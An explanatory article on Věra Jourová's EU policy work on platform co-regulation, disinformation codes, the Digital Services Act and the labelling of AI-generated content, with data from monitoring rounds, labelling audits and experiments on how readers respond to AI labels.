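# Věra Jourová on generative AI, disinformation and the labelling of AI content

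## Jourová's offices and her approach to regulating platforms

Věra Jourová is a Czech politician who spent ten years at the European Commission, the executive body that proposes EU laws. For the last five she was its Vice-President for Values and Transparency and one of its main voices on disinformation, which is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive or to gain money or political advantage, and that may cause public harm. She took up generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) late in her time there. In June 2023 she asked the large online platforms to start detecting and labelling AI-generated content immediately. Before the European elections of June 2024 she warned of deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear to show real people, places or events. She approached both disinformation and generative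 AI as she had approached platforms since 2016, by negotiating written commitments with the companies, publishing how well they kept them, and reminding them that legislation could follow.

Jourová worked in local and regional administration and as a consultant on EU matters before serving as Czech minister for regional development, for the ANO party, from January to October 2014. In November 2014 she became European Commissioner for Justice, Consumers and Gender Equality. That post covered privacy, and she had a role in adopting the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. She became a vice-president of the Commission in December 2019 and left the Commission on 30 November 2024. She then became an adviser to the Czech president, Petr Pavel, on European and international affairs. Since 2025 she has also been a pro-rector of Charles University in Prague, responsible for human resources development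 and new technologies.

### The 2016 hate speech code

In co-regulation, companies write and sign commitments while public authorities set the aims, monitor the results and hold legal powers in reserve. Pure self-regulation, by contrast, leaves the state no role in judging or enforcing the commitments. Jourová first tried co-regulation on a large scale as justice commissioner. On 31 May 2016, the Commission agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and Google's YouTube. "The internet is a place for free speech, not hate speech," she said at the launch, as The Sofia Globe reported in *EU, IT firms launch code of conduct against online hate speech*.

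The code committed the companies to a procedure for reviewing flagged posts, but created no new offence. A 2008 EU framework decision already obliged member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. Under the code, when someone flags a post, the company's reviewers compare it with the company's own rules and, "where necessary", with the national law implementing the framework decision. If the post breaks either, they remove it or block access to it. In the text agreed with the European Commission, the companies promised to review the majority of valid notices in less than 24 hours, so a company could take longer over nearly half of them and still meet the target.

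Nobody could enforce the code, so its effect depended on measuring how companies responded. For about six weeks in each round, civil society organisations and a few public bodies notified the companies of posts they judged illegal. They recorded how fast each company reacted, whether it removed the post and whether it replied. In the first round, 12 organisations in nine countries sent 600 notices, according to the European Commission's *Fighting illegal online hate speech* (2016). In the seventh, 36 organisations from 21 countries sent 3,634. The Commission published the results for each company. The averages below come from the Commission's February 2019 memo, *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, for the first four rounds, and from its *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) for the later ones.

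| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Flagged content removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28.2% |
| June 2017 | 51.4% | 59.1% |
| January 2018 | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| February 2019 | 88.9% | 71.7% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

Jourová used each publication to put pressure on the companies. In December 2016 she said they would "need to do more". In February 2019, when removals were two and a half times as high, she told them they were not "off the hook" and added that "we can always consider additional measures if efforts slow down", IAPP reported in *Monitoring report finds tech companies responding to flagged content*. In June 2020 she called the code "a success story", according to EU Neighbours South. Two years later the share of notices reviewed within a day had fallen by 26 points, and she called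 the trend "worrying".

It is hard to say how much of the early rise in removals was due to the code. The Commission considers a removal rate between 70% and 80% satisfactory, because some flagged posts turn out to be legal, so the companies went from very poor to roughly adequate in little more than a year. They also hired reviewers and improved their reporting tools in that time. But in *The European Commission’s Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* (2019), Barbora Bukovská of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, recounts that company reviewers in the first round often disagreed with the flaggers about whether a post was illegal, and that the Commission's later reports credited the flaggers with "higher quality" notices. Better notices would increase removals even if the companies changed nothing.

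The later decline is easier to interpret because the Commission kept its methodology the same. Figures in the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) also suggest that the averages made the companies' performance look better than it was. Some notices were sent through channels open to every user, and others through special channels for "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise. The removal rate for trusted flaggers' notices was 25.4 percentage points higher in 2022, up from 13.5 a year before, so an ordinary user who reported a post had a markedly worse chance of getting it removed than the average implies. YouTube removed 90.4% of what testers flagged and Twitter 45.4%. Twitter reviewed only 54.3% of notices within a day, the lowest share of any company, but this still counted as meeting the commitment.

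### Who decides what is lawful

On the day of the launch, two digital rights organisations, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, walked out of the Commission's talks with the industry. EDRi (2016) complained that the Commission had shut civil society out of the negotiations and that companies would now "take the lead" in policing controversial speech. Three days later, EDRi's *Guide to the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech* (2016) described what would happen to a flagged post. A reviewer first checks it against the company's terms of service, which ban illegal hate speech and a vaguer class of "hateful conduct". Since every illegal post also breaches the terms, the reviewer never needs to consult the law. The company removes the post, but nobody has established that it was a crime, no evidence reaches a prosecutor, and its author is free to repeat it. The company can also remove a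 lawful post that somebody finds hateful in the same way.

Academic and civil society lawyers took up the argument. In *Privatised enforcement and the right to freedom of expression*, Coche (2018) saw a risk of private censorship and wanted companies to be more open with the users whose posts they act on. Bukovská pointed out that the code gave those users no right of appeal. She also disputed that it was voluntary, since the companies had signed under threat of legislation.

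The Commission replied in its February 2019 memo that the code covered only speech that was already illegal and gave governments no right to take anything down. National courts remained responsible for interpreting the law, but a company that receives a valid alert has to assess it under existing EU law with or without the code. The Commission also saw "no sign of over-removal" in the results. Companies had removed 85.5% of flagged calls for murder or violence but only 58.5% of posts that used degrading words or pictures about a group, which suggested that reviewers were drawing distinctions.

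This refutes the idea that the code let governments delete speech. It is a much weaker answer to EDRi's argument, which concerned the order of the checks. The Commission and EDRi both describe companies checking posts against their own rules first, then against national law where necessary. The removal percentages don't settle the matter either. They show that reviewers removed a larger share of posts in grave cases, but no court examined the deleted posts, so nobody knows how many were lawful.

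Facebook, which ran its own appeals process, received 1.1 million appeals over hate speech decisions in the first quarter of 2019 and restored 130,000 posts, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019). These figures cover Facebook's hate speech decisions in general, not just notices under the code, but 130,000 is a lot of mistakes for one company in three months. In the 2022 round, the testing organisations sent 176 cases to police, prosecutors or other authorities and 3,634 notices to companies. The sample was not meant to be representative, but it fits EDRi's prediction that deletion would become the normal response and prosecution the exception.

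Bukovská's complaint about the threat of legislation seems to me a weaker one.

 The threat of law is what separates co-regulation from self-regulation, and Jourová made it in public.

### From hate speech to disinformation

Disinformation does not fit the 2016 model neatly, because much of it is legal. A company that promised to delete misleading claims within a day, as it can with incitement to violence, would have to delete lawful speech. The first Code of Practice on Disinformation, which platforms and the advertising industry adopted in October 2018, therefore contained no deletion target. By 2021 its signatories included Google, Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft, TikTok, Mozilla and several advertising associations.

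The Commission assessed that code in 2020 and was not satisfied. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on disinformation* (2021) lists its complaints: companies applied the code unevenly across platforms and countries, the code had no proper monitoring or performance indicators, it gave researchers no commitments on access to data, and too few advertising firms had joined. The disinformation code lacked the regular measurement that had made the hate speech code effective.

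Jourová, by then Vice-President, gave her answer in the European Democracy Action Plan of 3 December 2020. The European Commission's *European Democracy Action Plan* (2020) divides it into three strands. In the first, on free and fair elections, the Commission promised legislation on political advertising, among other measures. The second, on media freedom, included measures on the safety of journalists and on abusive lawsuits meant to silence them. In the third, on disinformation, the Commission undertook to turn the 2018 code into a co-regulatory framework. The full text, the European Commission's *On the European democracy action plan* (2020), describes the planned Digital Services Act (DSA) as a "co-regulatory backstop" for the revised code. The Commission also wrote that its measures could not restrict access to legal content and would instead address advertising income, fake accounts,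 and the ranking systems that determine what people see.

On 26 May 2021 Jourová and Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, published guidance on what the new code should contain. The European Commission's *Find out more about recent measures to strengthen the Code of Practice* describes two kinds of indicator. "Service level" indicators would measure the results of each company's policies, and "structural" indicators would measure the code's overall effect on disinformation in the EU. Riskier services would report every six months and the other signatories once a year. Joining would stay voluntary, even after the DSA became law.

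The companies and other prospective signatories then redrafted the text, with Oreste Pollicino, a law professor at Bocconi University, as "honest broker". Jourová warned in October 2021 that the result "cannot fall short" of the guidance. The Commission had wanted the new text by the end of 2021 but received it on 16 June 2022.

### The 2022 code and the Digital Services Act

The strengthened code had 34 signatories at its launch, including Meta, Google, Twitter, TikTok and Microsoft, as well as fact-checkers, advertising technology firms and civil society groups. It contains 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, according to *Latest reports under the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Ó Fathaigh, 2024). The earlier hate speech code had 12 commitments on three pages, according to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025). The strengthened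 code is longer partly because its signatories do different kinds of work. Each signatory picks the commitments relevant to its services and answers only for those, since a fact-checking organisation, for example, has no advertising system to clean up.

The commitments cover advertising revenue for those who spread disinformation, the transparency of political advertising, manipulative behaviour such as fake accounts and bots, tools for users to recognise and flag disinformation, fact-checking in all EU languages, and data for researchers. Signatories had six months to carry out the commitments they had chosen and had to send the Commission a first report at the beginning of 2023, according to the European Commission's *Disinformation* (2022). A public website, the Transparency Centre, summarises their work. A permanent task force, chaired by the Commission, meets at least every six months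 and can adapt the commitments to new technology or a crisis.

Under the hate speech code, outsiders sent test notices to the companies and timed the response. The disinformation code did not adopt this method. The companies supply the numbers themselves, and the Commission assesses them with advice from media regulators and the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers. Jourová called the code "an efficient instrument" when she welcomed the signatories' reports on their own work around the 2024 elections.

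The DSA, which entered into force on 16 November 2022, is the legal half of the arrangement. Platforms must give users a clear way to report illegal content, prioritise notices from trusted flaggers, tell people what became of their reports and let them challenge decisions. The Commission drew several of these duties from its experience with the hate speech code. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, including the spread of disinformation, take measures to reduce those risks, and undergo an independent audit every year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

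The Commission and the signatories intended the 2022 code to become a code of conduct under the DSA, a step they completed in July 2025. Breton said at the launch that a very large platform could be fined if it kept breaking the code and also failed to reduce its risks adequately. The second condition matters more, because platforms are penalised under the DSA for failing to deal with risks, and following the code is one recognised way of dealing with them. A platform that never signed must still assess and mitigate its risks in the same way. Inside Global Tech explains in *Introduction of the revised code of conduct and the Digital Services Act* (2025) that participation in a code does not by itself establish compliance with the law.

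The hate speech code made the same move in January 2025, in a revised version with 12 signatories. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) covers a test in late 2025 in which Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube received relevant notices. They met the commitment to review most notices within 24 hours. However, all except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, often because the testers had used the wrong reporting channel. The Commission has changed the method too much for these results to show whether the decline of 2021 and 2022 has reversed.

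### AI policy and her views since leaving office

Jourová came to AI policy through the disinformation code. Its commitments on manipulative behaviour already covered malicious deepfakes in 2022, and the task force could add to them as the technology changed. She could therefore make demands of the signatories about AI-generated content when the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, had not yet imposed the binding disclosure duties in its Article 50.

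The 2022 code relies a good deal on users to recognise and flag disinformation once they have better tools, and Jourová has become more pessimistic about this part of the approach since leaving Brussels. In a column about social networks and children for the Czech weekly Respekt on 26 August 2026, she wrote that she had long hoped society would try to free itself from the grip of algorithms out of a plain instinct for self-preservation. "I was wrong," she wrote, as no social reaction strong enough to change the balance of power had come. She compared the moment to November 1989, when she looked down on a full Wenceslas Square from a bus leaving Prague and hoped that parents would no longer let the communist regime beat their children. She admitted that the comparison was probably a poor one, and thought it somewhat unfair to blame the networks for all the world's miseries.

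## The June 2023 call to label AI-generated content

On 5 June 2023 Jourová met the 44 signatories of the disinformation code, which Twitter had left the month before, and asked them to label content made with AI. Labels inform readers without removing posts, so they suit a code that deals largely with lawful content. *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Pingen, 2023) lists generative AI as one of four subjects on the agenda, along with fact-checking, data for researchers and tools for users. Jourová told reporters that chatbots could produce convincing text in seconds, that image generators could show events that never happened, and that voice software could imitate a person from a few seconds of speech (Birchard, *AI content*, 2023).

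*Europe calls for tech companies to fight disinformation by labeling AI-generated content* (Chan, 2023) describes two separate demands by Jourová. She wanted companies that had built generative AI into their services, such as Microsoft with its Bing search engine and Google with its Bard chatbot, to add safeguards so that "malicious actors" could not use them to generate disinformation. She wanted companies whose services could spread AI-made disinformation to introduce technology to recognise it and label it clearly for users, starting "immediately". Both demands applied to Google, which runs YouTube as well as Bard. Jourová also asked the signatories to open a separate track within the code for generative AI, according to ETCentric's *EU Urges Tech Companies to Label All AI-Generated Content*.

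Chan reports that Jourová said EU rules aim to protect free speech but that she saw no "right for the machines" to have it. The remark leaves out the person who posts the machine's output, who does have that right. If the label is correct, labelling is easier to defend than deletion because the post stays up.

The 2022 code already mentioned deepfakes but did not commit signatories to labelling every one they found. Its Commitment 15 applies to signatories that develop or operate AI systems and spread AI-generated or manipulated content through their services. They agree to consider the transparency duties in the proposed AI Act and to have policies against the manipulative practices it would prohibit. The code's examples of these policies are warning users and proactively detecting such content. The DSA explicitly lists clear marking of deepfakes among the measures very large platforms can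 take to reduce their risks, but its duties for those platforms only began in late August 2023. Bloomberg's *EU Urges Big Tech to Alert Users About AI's 'Dark Sides'* (2023) predicted that companies would have until 2026 to comply with the AI Act, which turned out to be right for labelling. In the meantime, Jourová could not penalise a signatory that ignored her call.

### Reading marks and guessing from content

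Most platforms ask uploaders to say whether a realistic post is AI-made. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes such rules at Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn. People who set out to deceive will not disclose this, so platforms that want to catch them must either detect a mark left by the generator or infer AI origin from the content itself.

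A generator marks its output by placing a machine-readable signal in it. One kind of mark is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. Under the C2PA standard, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the generator attaches a cryptographically signed record of the tool used, the author and later edits. A screenshot produces a new file without that record, and platforms that do not support the standard may remove it when users share the file. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Editing and compression can still damage it, and companies use different schemes that often do not work together (Bertuzzi, 2026, *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes*). A picture without either kind of mark can still be AI-generated, because someone may have removed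 the mark or used a tool that never added one.

Detectors work without cooperation from the generator's developer. They are usually machine learning models that look for traces of the generation process too faint for people to notice. They have trouble with output from generators they were not trained on and with content altered to evade detection. They also flag some genuine content, which is a bigger problem than their accuracy rates suggest.

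Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts are AI-made. A detector catches 95% of those, or 475 posts, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,500, or 190 posts. The platform attaches 665 labels, and 190 of them (29%) are wrong. If only 100 of the 10,000 posts were AI-made, the same detector would produce 95 correct labels and 198 wrong ones, making about two-thirds of the labels wrong. If 2,500 were AI-made, about 6% of the labels would be wrong. The platform can set the detector to flag fewer posts, but the detector will then miss more AI content.

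Jourová had asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whether the company had developed technology fast enough to detect AI output and show people that they were not reading text by a human. He said yes, but that Google was still improving it, and she told reporters that this reassured her. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, was more doubtful. He told Birchard that nothing guaranteed detection in real time and that companies' "best-effort" results would probably be "far from 100%". Both answers could be true, since a working detector can still miss a great deal. Text, which Jourová had asked about, is particularly difficult because anyone can copy the words without the file's metadata.

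In their next reports under the code, submitted on 26 September 2023, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok described recent efforts to provide safeguards for generative AI. According to Akin's *Signatories to the Code of Practice on Disinformation Fight Online Disinformation* (2023), Jourová commended the platforms for "starting to put in place safeguards" that told users about synthetic content, and urged them to intensify this work because of the risk to elections. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, later collected the companies' public promises to help users identify AI content. Its examples from Meta, LinkedIn and Google date from February, May and September 2024, eight to fifteen months after Jourová had called for immediate labelling.

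### Article 50 and the 2026 code

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, made part of the request law but assigned the duties differently. Article 50 places them on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and on deployers, which use those systems professionally. It places no duty on platforms for hosting other people's content.

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
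|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system launched on or after 2 August 2026 | Mark output in a machine-readable form | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a system already on the market before then | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| Very large platform | Assess and reduce its risks under the DSA | Late August 2023 |
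| Private individual | None under Article 50 | – |

The duties have several exceptions. Deployers need not disclose AI-written text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. They can disclose evidently artistic or satirical deepfakes in a way that does not spoil the work. Providers must make their marks effective and robust only "as far as technically feasible", in the European Commission's wording. The later date for older systems comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Nobody has to retroactively mark or label content made before 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Providers that fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

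If a man at home makes a fake video of a minister and posts it on Facebook, the company that provides the video generator must mark the file. The man has no duty to disclose anything, because he is not acting professionally. Article 50 does not require Facebook to read the mark or show a label either. Under the DSA, Facebook's parent company, Meta, must address the risk from such videos, and labelling them is one way to do so. A regulator would judge Meta's measures as a whole, so a single missing label would be unlikely to break the law.

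Jourová had asked platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. The AI Act made marking and disclosure compulsory mainly for other companies, or for the same companies in another role, and left platforms with a general duty to manage risk. Article 50 does not include her demand that generators prevent disinformation. A provider whose system produces a false but convincing news photograph meets its marking duty if it marks the photograph properly.

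The Commission again supported the law with a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June 2026. Providers that sign its first section promise to make the marks on AI-generated content as hard to remove as they can, to offer a tool that checks for them, and to test both before launching a system. Deployers that sign the second section agree to use visible icons or labels (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). A study for the Commission had recommended several layers of marking and detection because no single technique was good enough. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 50. Companies that use other measures have to convince the national authorities that those measures are adequate.

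About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026 and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission. The first section has 103 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The second has 219, many of them advertising agencies, small consultancies and news sites. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not sign it. TikTok, X and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, appear on neither list. They must still meet any Article 50 duties that apply to them, but the platforms that carry much of Europe's AI content have not committed to visible labels under the code.

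### How much AI content carries a label

In its first audit, in autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to test whether the platforms would label them. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

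For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the items Indicator posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved since the first audit. Whether an item was labelled depended on the generator, the upload device and the platform. Meta, for instance, did not appear to add C2PA metadata to images from meta.ai, although it sits on the steering committee of the group that promotes the standard.

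This was an easy test, because the content came from large companies that had publicly promised to support labelling. Renda's doubt about detection explains little of the failure, since a platform that can read a mark does not need to guess whether content is AI-generated. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, told Indicator that the results showed such voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Four of the five platforms improved within months, which suggests that this is a little harsh, but also that they could have done much of the work earlier.

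A second kind of study looks at the misleading content that users encounter. SIMODS, a project led by the non-profit Science Feedback, measures misinformation (false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive) on six very large platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. It was designed to supply the "structural" indicators that the Commission had asked for in 2021. Its researchers draw random samples of posts on public-interest topics, giving more weight to posts with more views, and professional fact-checkers assess them. In October 2025 they also recorded for the first time whether the misinformation contained AI-generated images or video. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* puts the share that did at 24% on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram and zero on LinkedIn.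 Health was the main subject on TikTok and YouTube, where posts often used invented doctors or imitations of real ones.

Only 16.5% of this AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These add up to roughly the total, so they appear to be each platform's contribution to the overall rate, not its own labelling rate. The overall rate is half the one in Indicator's first audit, at about the same time. This could be because people who spread falsehoods disclose less and use tools that leave no marks, but the two samples are too different to prove it.

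Both studies took place before the Article 50 duties began, so they show what platforms did under voluntary commitments and the DSA. In September 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called Meta's rules for AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to give priority to AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). On 2 December, the day the marking duty reached older systems, Meta announced that realistic AI images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram must carry a label. It will limit the reach of posts that break the rule and stop recommending repeat offenders to new audiences (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*).

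This is close to what Jourová wanted three and a half years earlier, and somewhat stricter. It also makes detection errors more harmful. In the example above, the 190 people whose genuine posts the detector flagged would have been wrongly labelled and also lost part of their audience. Meta lets people in that position request a review.

### What readers make of a label

An AI label shows how an image was made, not whether the accompanying claim is true, and experiments suggest that many readers confuse the two. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people news posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Participants relied on the labels instead of assessing the claims. As legislators hoped, they became less likely to believe false claims with labelled AI images, but they also became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less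 likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports similar results from two larger survey experiments with 11,044 participants. Labels reduced belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. When only some AI images had labels, people considered the unlabelled content more authentic.

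Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan measured how much labelling some images makes unlabelled ones seem more authentic in *Implied Authenticity Effect*. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. One group saw no labels. The other two saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations, a modest effect. They raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much.

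At the SIMODS labelling rate, about five pieces of AI-generated misinformation go unlabelled for every one that is labelled. An unlabelled fake gains about a fifth as much credibility as a labelled one loses, so the gains would roughly cancel the losses. This calculation is rough, because a quarter of the posts in the experiment had labels, and labels may affect other images less in a feed where they are rare. The participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and mostly well educated. Still, the calculation suggests that partial labelling may do little to reduce belief in fakes overall, and that raising the share of AI content with labels matters more than the design of the label.

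However, labels are unlikely to cover all AI-generated content. UniSC's *New EU laws make AI content labels compulsory* points out that people who make deceptive content are the least likely to disclose it, so a public used to labels could become easier to fool. Meta worries instead that a "growing array of different labels" will overwhelm people, as quoted in PetaPixel's *EU to Require Labels on Realistic AI Images From Sunday* (2026). Meta has an interest in making this objection because it would have to display the labels, and Instagram's result of 15 labels on 105 posts suggests that too few labels is the more pressing problem.

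Labels can also fail when readers see and understand them. In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found that telling people AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). AI authorship does not make a good argument worse, so this result is less troubling than it may seem. But it does mean that disclosure offers little protection against well-argued AI-written propaganda that contains no fake pictures.

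Some researchers have therefore tested labels that warn about harm instead of describing how content was made. One such label, "Misleading", reduced perceived authenticity in the German experiment, as the neutral label did. But a platform can attach an "AI-generated" label automatically when it finds a watermark, whereas a "Misleading" label requires a fact-checker to check the claim. Fact-checking is slower, and false claims need it whether or not the images with them are AI-generated.

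## Twitter's exit from the disinformation code

Twitter left the disinformation code ten days before 5 June 2023, when Jourová asked signatories for AI labels, so it was not among them. It had signed the 2022 code before Elon Musk bought the company late that year. In February 2023 it was the only major platform to send the Commission an incomplete first report. *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says* (Krukowska, 2023) describes the report as short of data and lacking a commitment to empower fact-checkers. Belga's *EU Commission warns Twitter* adds that it gave little or no explanation of how the company would counter foreign influence. In an interview with Belga, Jourová warned Musk to take disinformation seriously, when the Commission was about to gain the power to penalise Twitter under the DSA.

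Twitter withdrew from the code on 26 May, according to Agence Europe's *Věra Jourová believes Twitter made a mistake by leaving EU Code*. At her press briefing on 5 June, Jourová called the exit a mistake and said of the company, "They chose confrontation." Chan reported her saying that Twitter had "attracted a lot of attention" by leaving and that the Commission would examine its compliance with EU law "vigorously and urgently". She also spoke with regret about the Twitter employees who had worked with the Commission, calling them "very competent and determined", according to Pitchers (2023), in *Twitter has chosen 'confrontation' with Brussels over disinformation code of conduct*. Her method relied on people like them because it needed someone inside each company who wanted the commitments to work.

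### What leaving changed in law

Twitter no longer had to report on its commitments or join the code's task force, and it took no part in the planned work on AI labels. Nobody could have enforced these duties in court, so Twitter broke no law by giving them up.

Twitter's duties under the DSA did not change when it left the code. The Commission had designated it a very large online platform on 25 April 2023, a month before the exit, because it had 112 million monthly users in the EU (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*). Those duties took effect on 25 August. But Twitter could no longer cite its participation in the code as evidence that it was reducing its risks, and would have to show that its own measures were good enough.

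Jourová's promise of scrutiny went a little further than the law. Leaving a code is not an offence under the DSA, yet she presented Twitter's departure as a reason for the Commission to examine the company more closely. A regulator can reasonably start with the company that has stopped reporting, but companies still in the code could also conclude that they would face more scrutiny if they left.

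### The 2023 pilot study

On 26 September 2023 Jourová said that X, formerly Twitter, had the "largest ratio of mis/disinformation posts". She said X still had to comply with "the hard law", so Musk was not "off the hook". DW's headline, *EU says Elon Musk's X is biggest source of disinformation* (2023), was broader than her statement.

Her evidence was a pilot study in which TrustLab, a company that measures harmful content, examined Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. According to TrustLab's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (2023), analysts in each country collected false claims on subjects such as elections, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. In each of three rounds over six weeks, they drew 40 claims per country and reduced them to keywords. Local analysts then opened new accounts, typed the keywords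 into each platform's own search function and collected up to five posts per search. Trained reviewers checked the resulting 6,155 posts for false or misleading content.

TrustLab called the share of these posts that were misleading "discoverability". Twitter had the highest, at 42.8%, followed by Facebook at 31.3%, and YouTube had the lowest, at 8.2%. Misleading posts on Twitter also received almost twice as much engagement on average as the other posts in the sample, although their absolute engagement was relatively low.

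Jourová's wording was therefore close to the finding, but she did not say that it covered only top search results. About 43 in 100 of the top results were misleading when a user searched Twitter for a disputed subject. The study does not show what share of all posts on Twitter were misleading, because TrustLab had no access to the platforms' internal data and could not draw a random sample. It gives even less support to DW's "biggest source", which would require a count of all the disinformation each platform spreads.

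Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn commissioned the study, and X left the code partway through it. It is awkward that X's competitors paid for a comparison in which X came last, although Meta's Facebook came second to last. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) was more concerned about the tight timetable and limited budget that the platforms had agreed to. EDMO's *The first pilot measurement of Structural Indicators published* also notes that TrustLab itself added discoverability to the measures EDMO had proposed.

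The SIMODS project's October 2025 measurement, which used view-weighted random samples, came closer to what Jourová's statement suggested. Science Feedback also compared interactions per post per 1,000 followers for low- and high-credibility accounts.

| Platform | Misleading share of posts, October 2025 | Interactions of low-credibility accounts relative to high-credibility ones |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | About 2 times |
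| Facebook | 15% | About 9 times |
| YouTube | 12% | About 11 times |
| X | 11% | About 10 times |
| Instagram | 8% | About 4 times |
| LinkedIn | 1% | No significant difference |

TikTok stayed in the code and X left, yet TikTok's share was more than twice X's. Membership clearly does not guarantee a cleaner platform. The figures cannot show whether the code achieved anything, because nobody knows what TikTok's share would have been without it. They also do not show that X improved after 2023, because the 43% is a share of search results and the 11% is a share of viewed posts.

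X does worse on the other measure. The advantage of its low-credibility accounts rose from about four times to about ten times between the project's first and second rounds. Their audiences were also growing roughly 3.5 times as fast as those of credible accounts, a gap the researchers found on no other platform.

### Proceedings and penalties against X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, the first under the DSA. One part concerned illegal content and how X handles reports of it. Another part, which deals with disinformation, concerned "information manipulation", according to *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission wanted to know whether X's measures worked, in particular Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to posts.

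In October 2024, while it was pending and weeks before she left office, Jourová called Musk a "promoter of evil" who was "not able to recognize good and evil", according to POLITICO's *Elon Musk is a 'promoter of evil,' EU rule-of-law chief says* (2024). She was talking mainly about hatred on X, including antisemitic posts. Musk called her the "embodiment of evil" in return, according to Smith (2024), in *Elon Musk calls Czech EU commissioner 'embodiment of evil'*. EUROPEUM's *Jourová is banal evil, Musk said* (2024) quotes her reply in the Czech weekly Respekt that December, that she had defended half a billion Europeans.

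The phrase was a moral judgement, and no finding in the case depended on it, but it was unwise. Jourová was a vice-president of the Commission, which was investigating X. By publicly condemning X's owner before the Commission reached a decision, she made it easier for X's defenders to call the case political.

The decision came on 5 December 2025, a year after her departure, when the Commission fined X €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches:

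- X sold its blue checkmark in a way that deceived users and exposed them to scams and impersonation.
- Its public record of advertisements was unreliable and lacked required information.
- It obstructed researchers' access to public data.

None of these breaches involved leaving disinformation online, but researchers need the advertising record and the data to find out how much of it there is and who pays to spread it. The investigation into illegal content and information manipulation remained open, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission fined X EUR 120 million for breaching transparency obligations*.

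On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a second case, about Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. Users had asked it to alter photographs of real people, and the results included sexualised images of children. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced such risks before it introduced Grok's functions, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The case involves generative AI but mainly concerns illegal images. On the same day the Commission extended the 2023 proceedings on X's recommender systems, which choose the posts that users see. That extension could bear on disinformation, depending on what investigators find.

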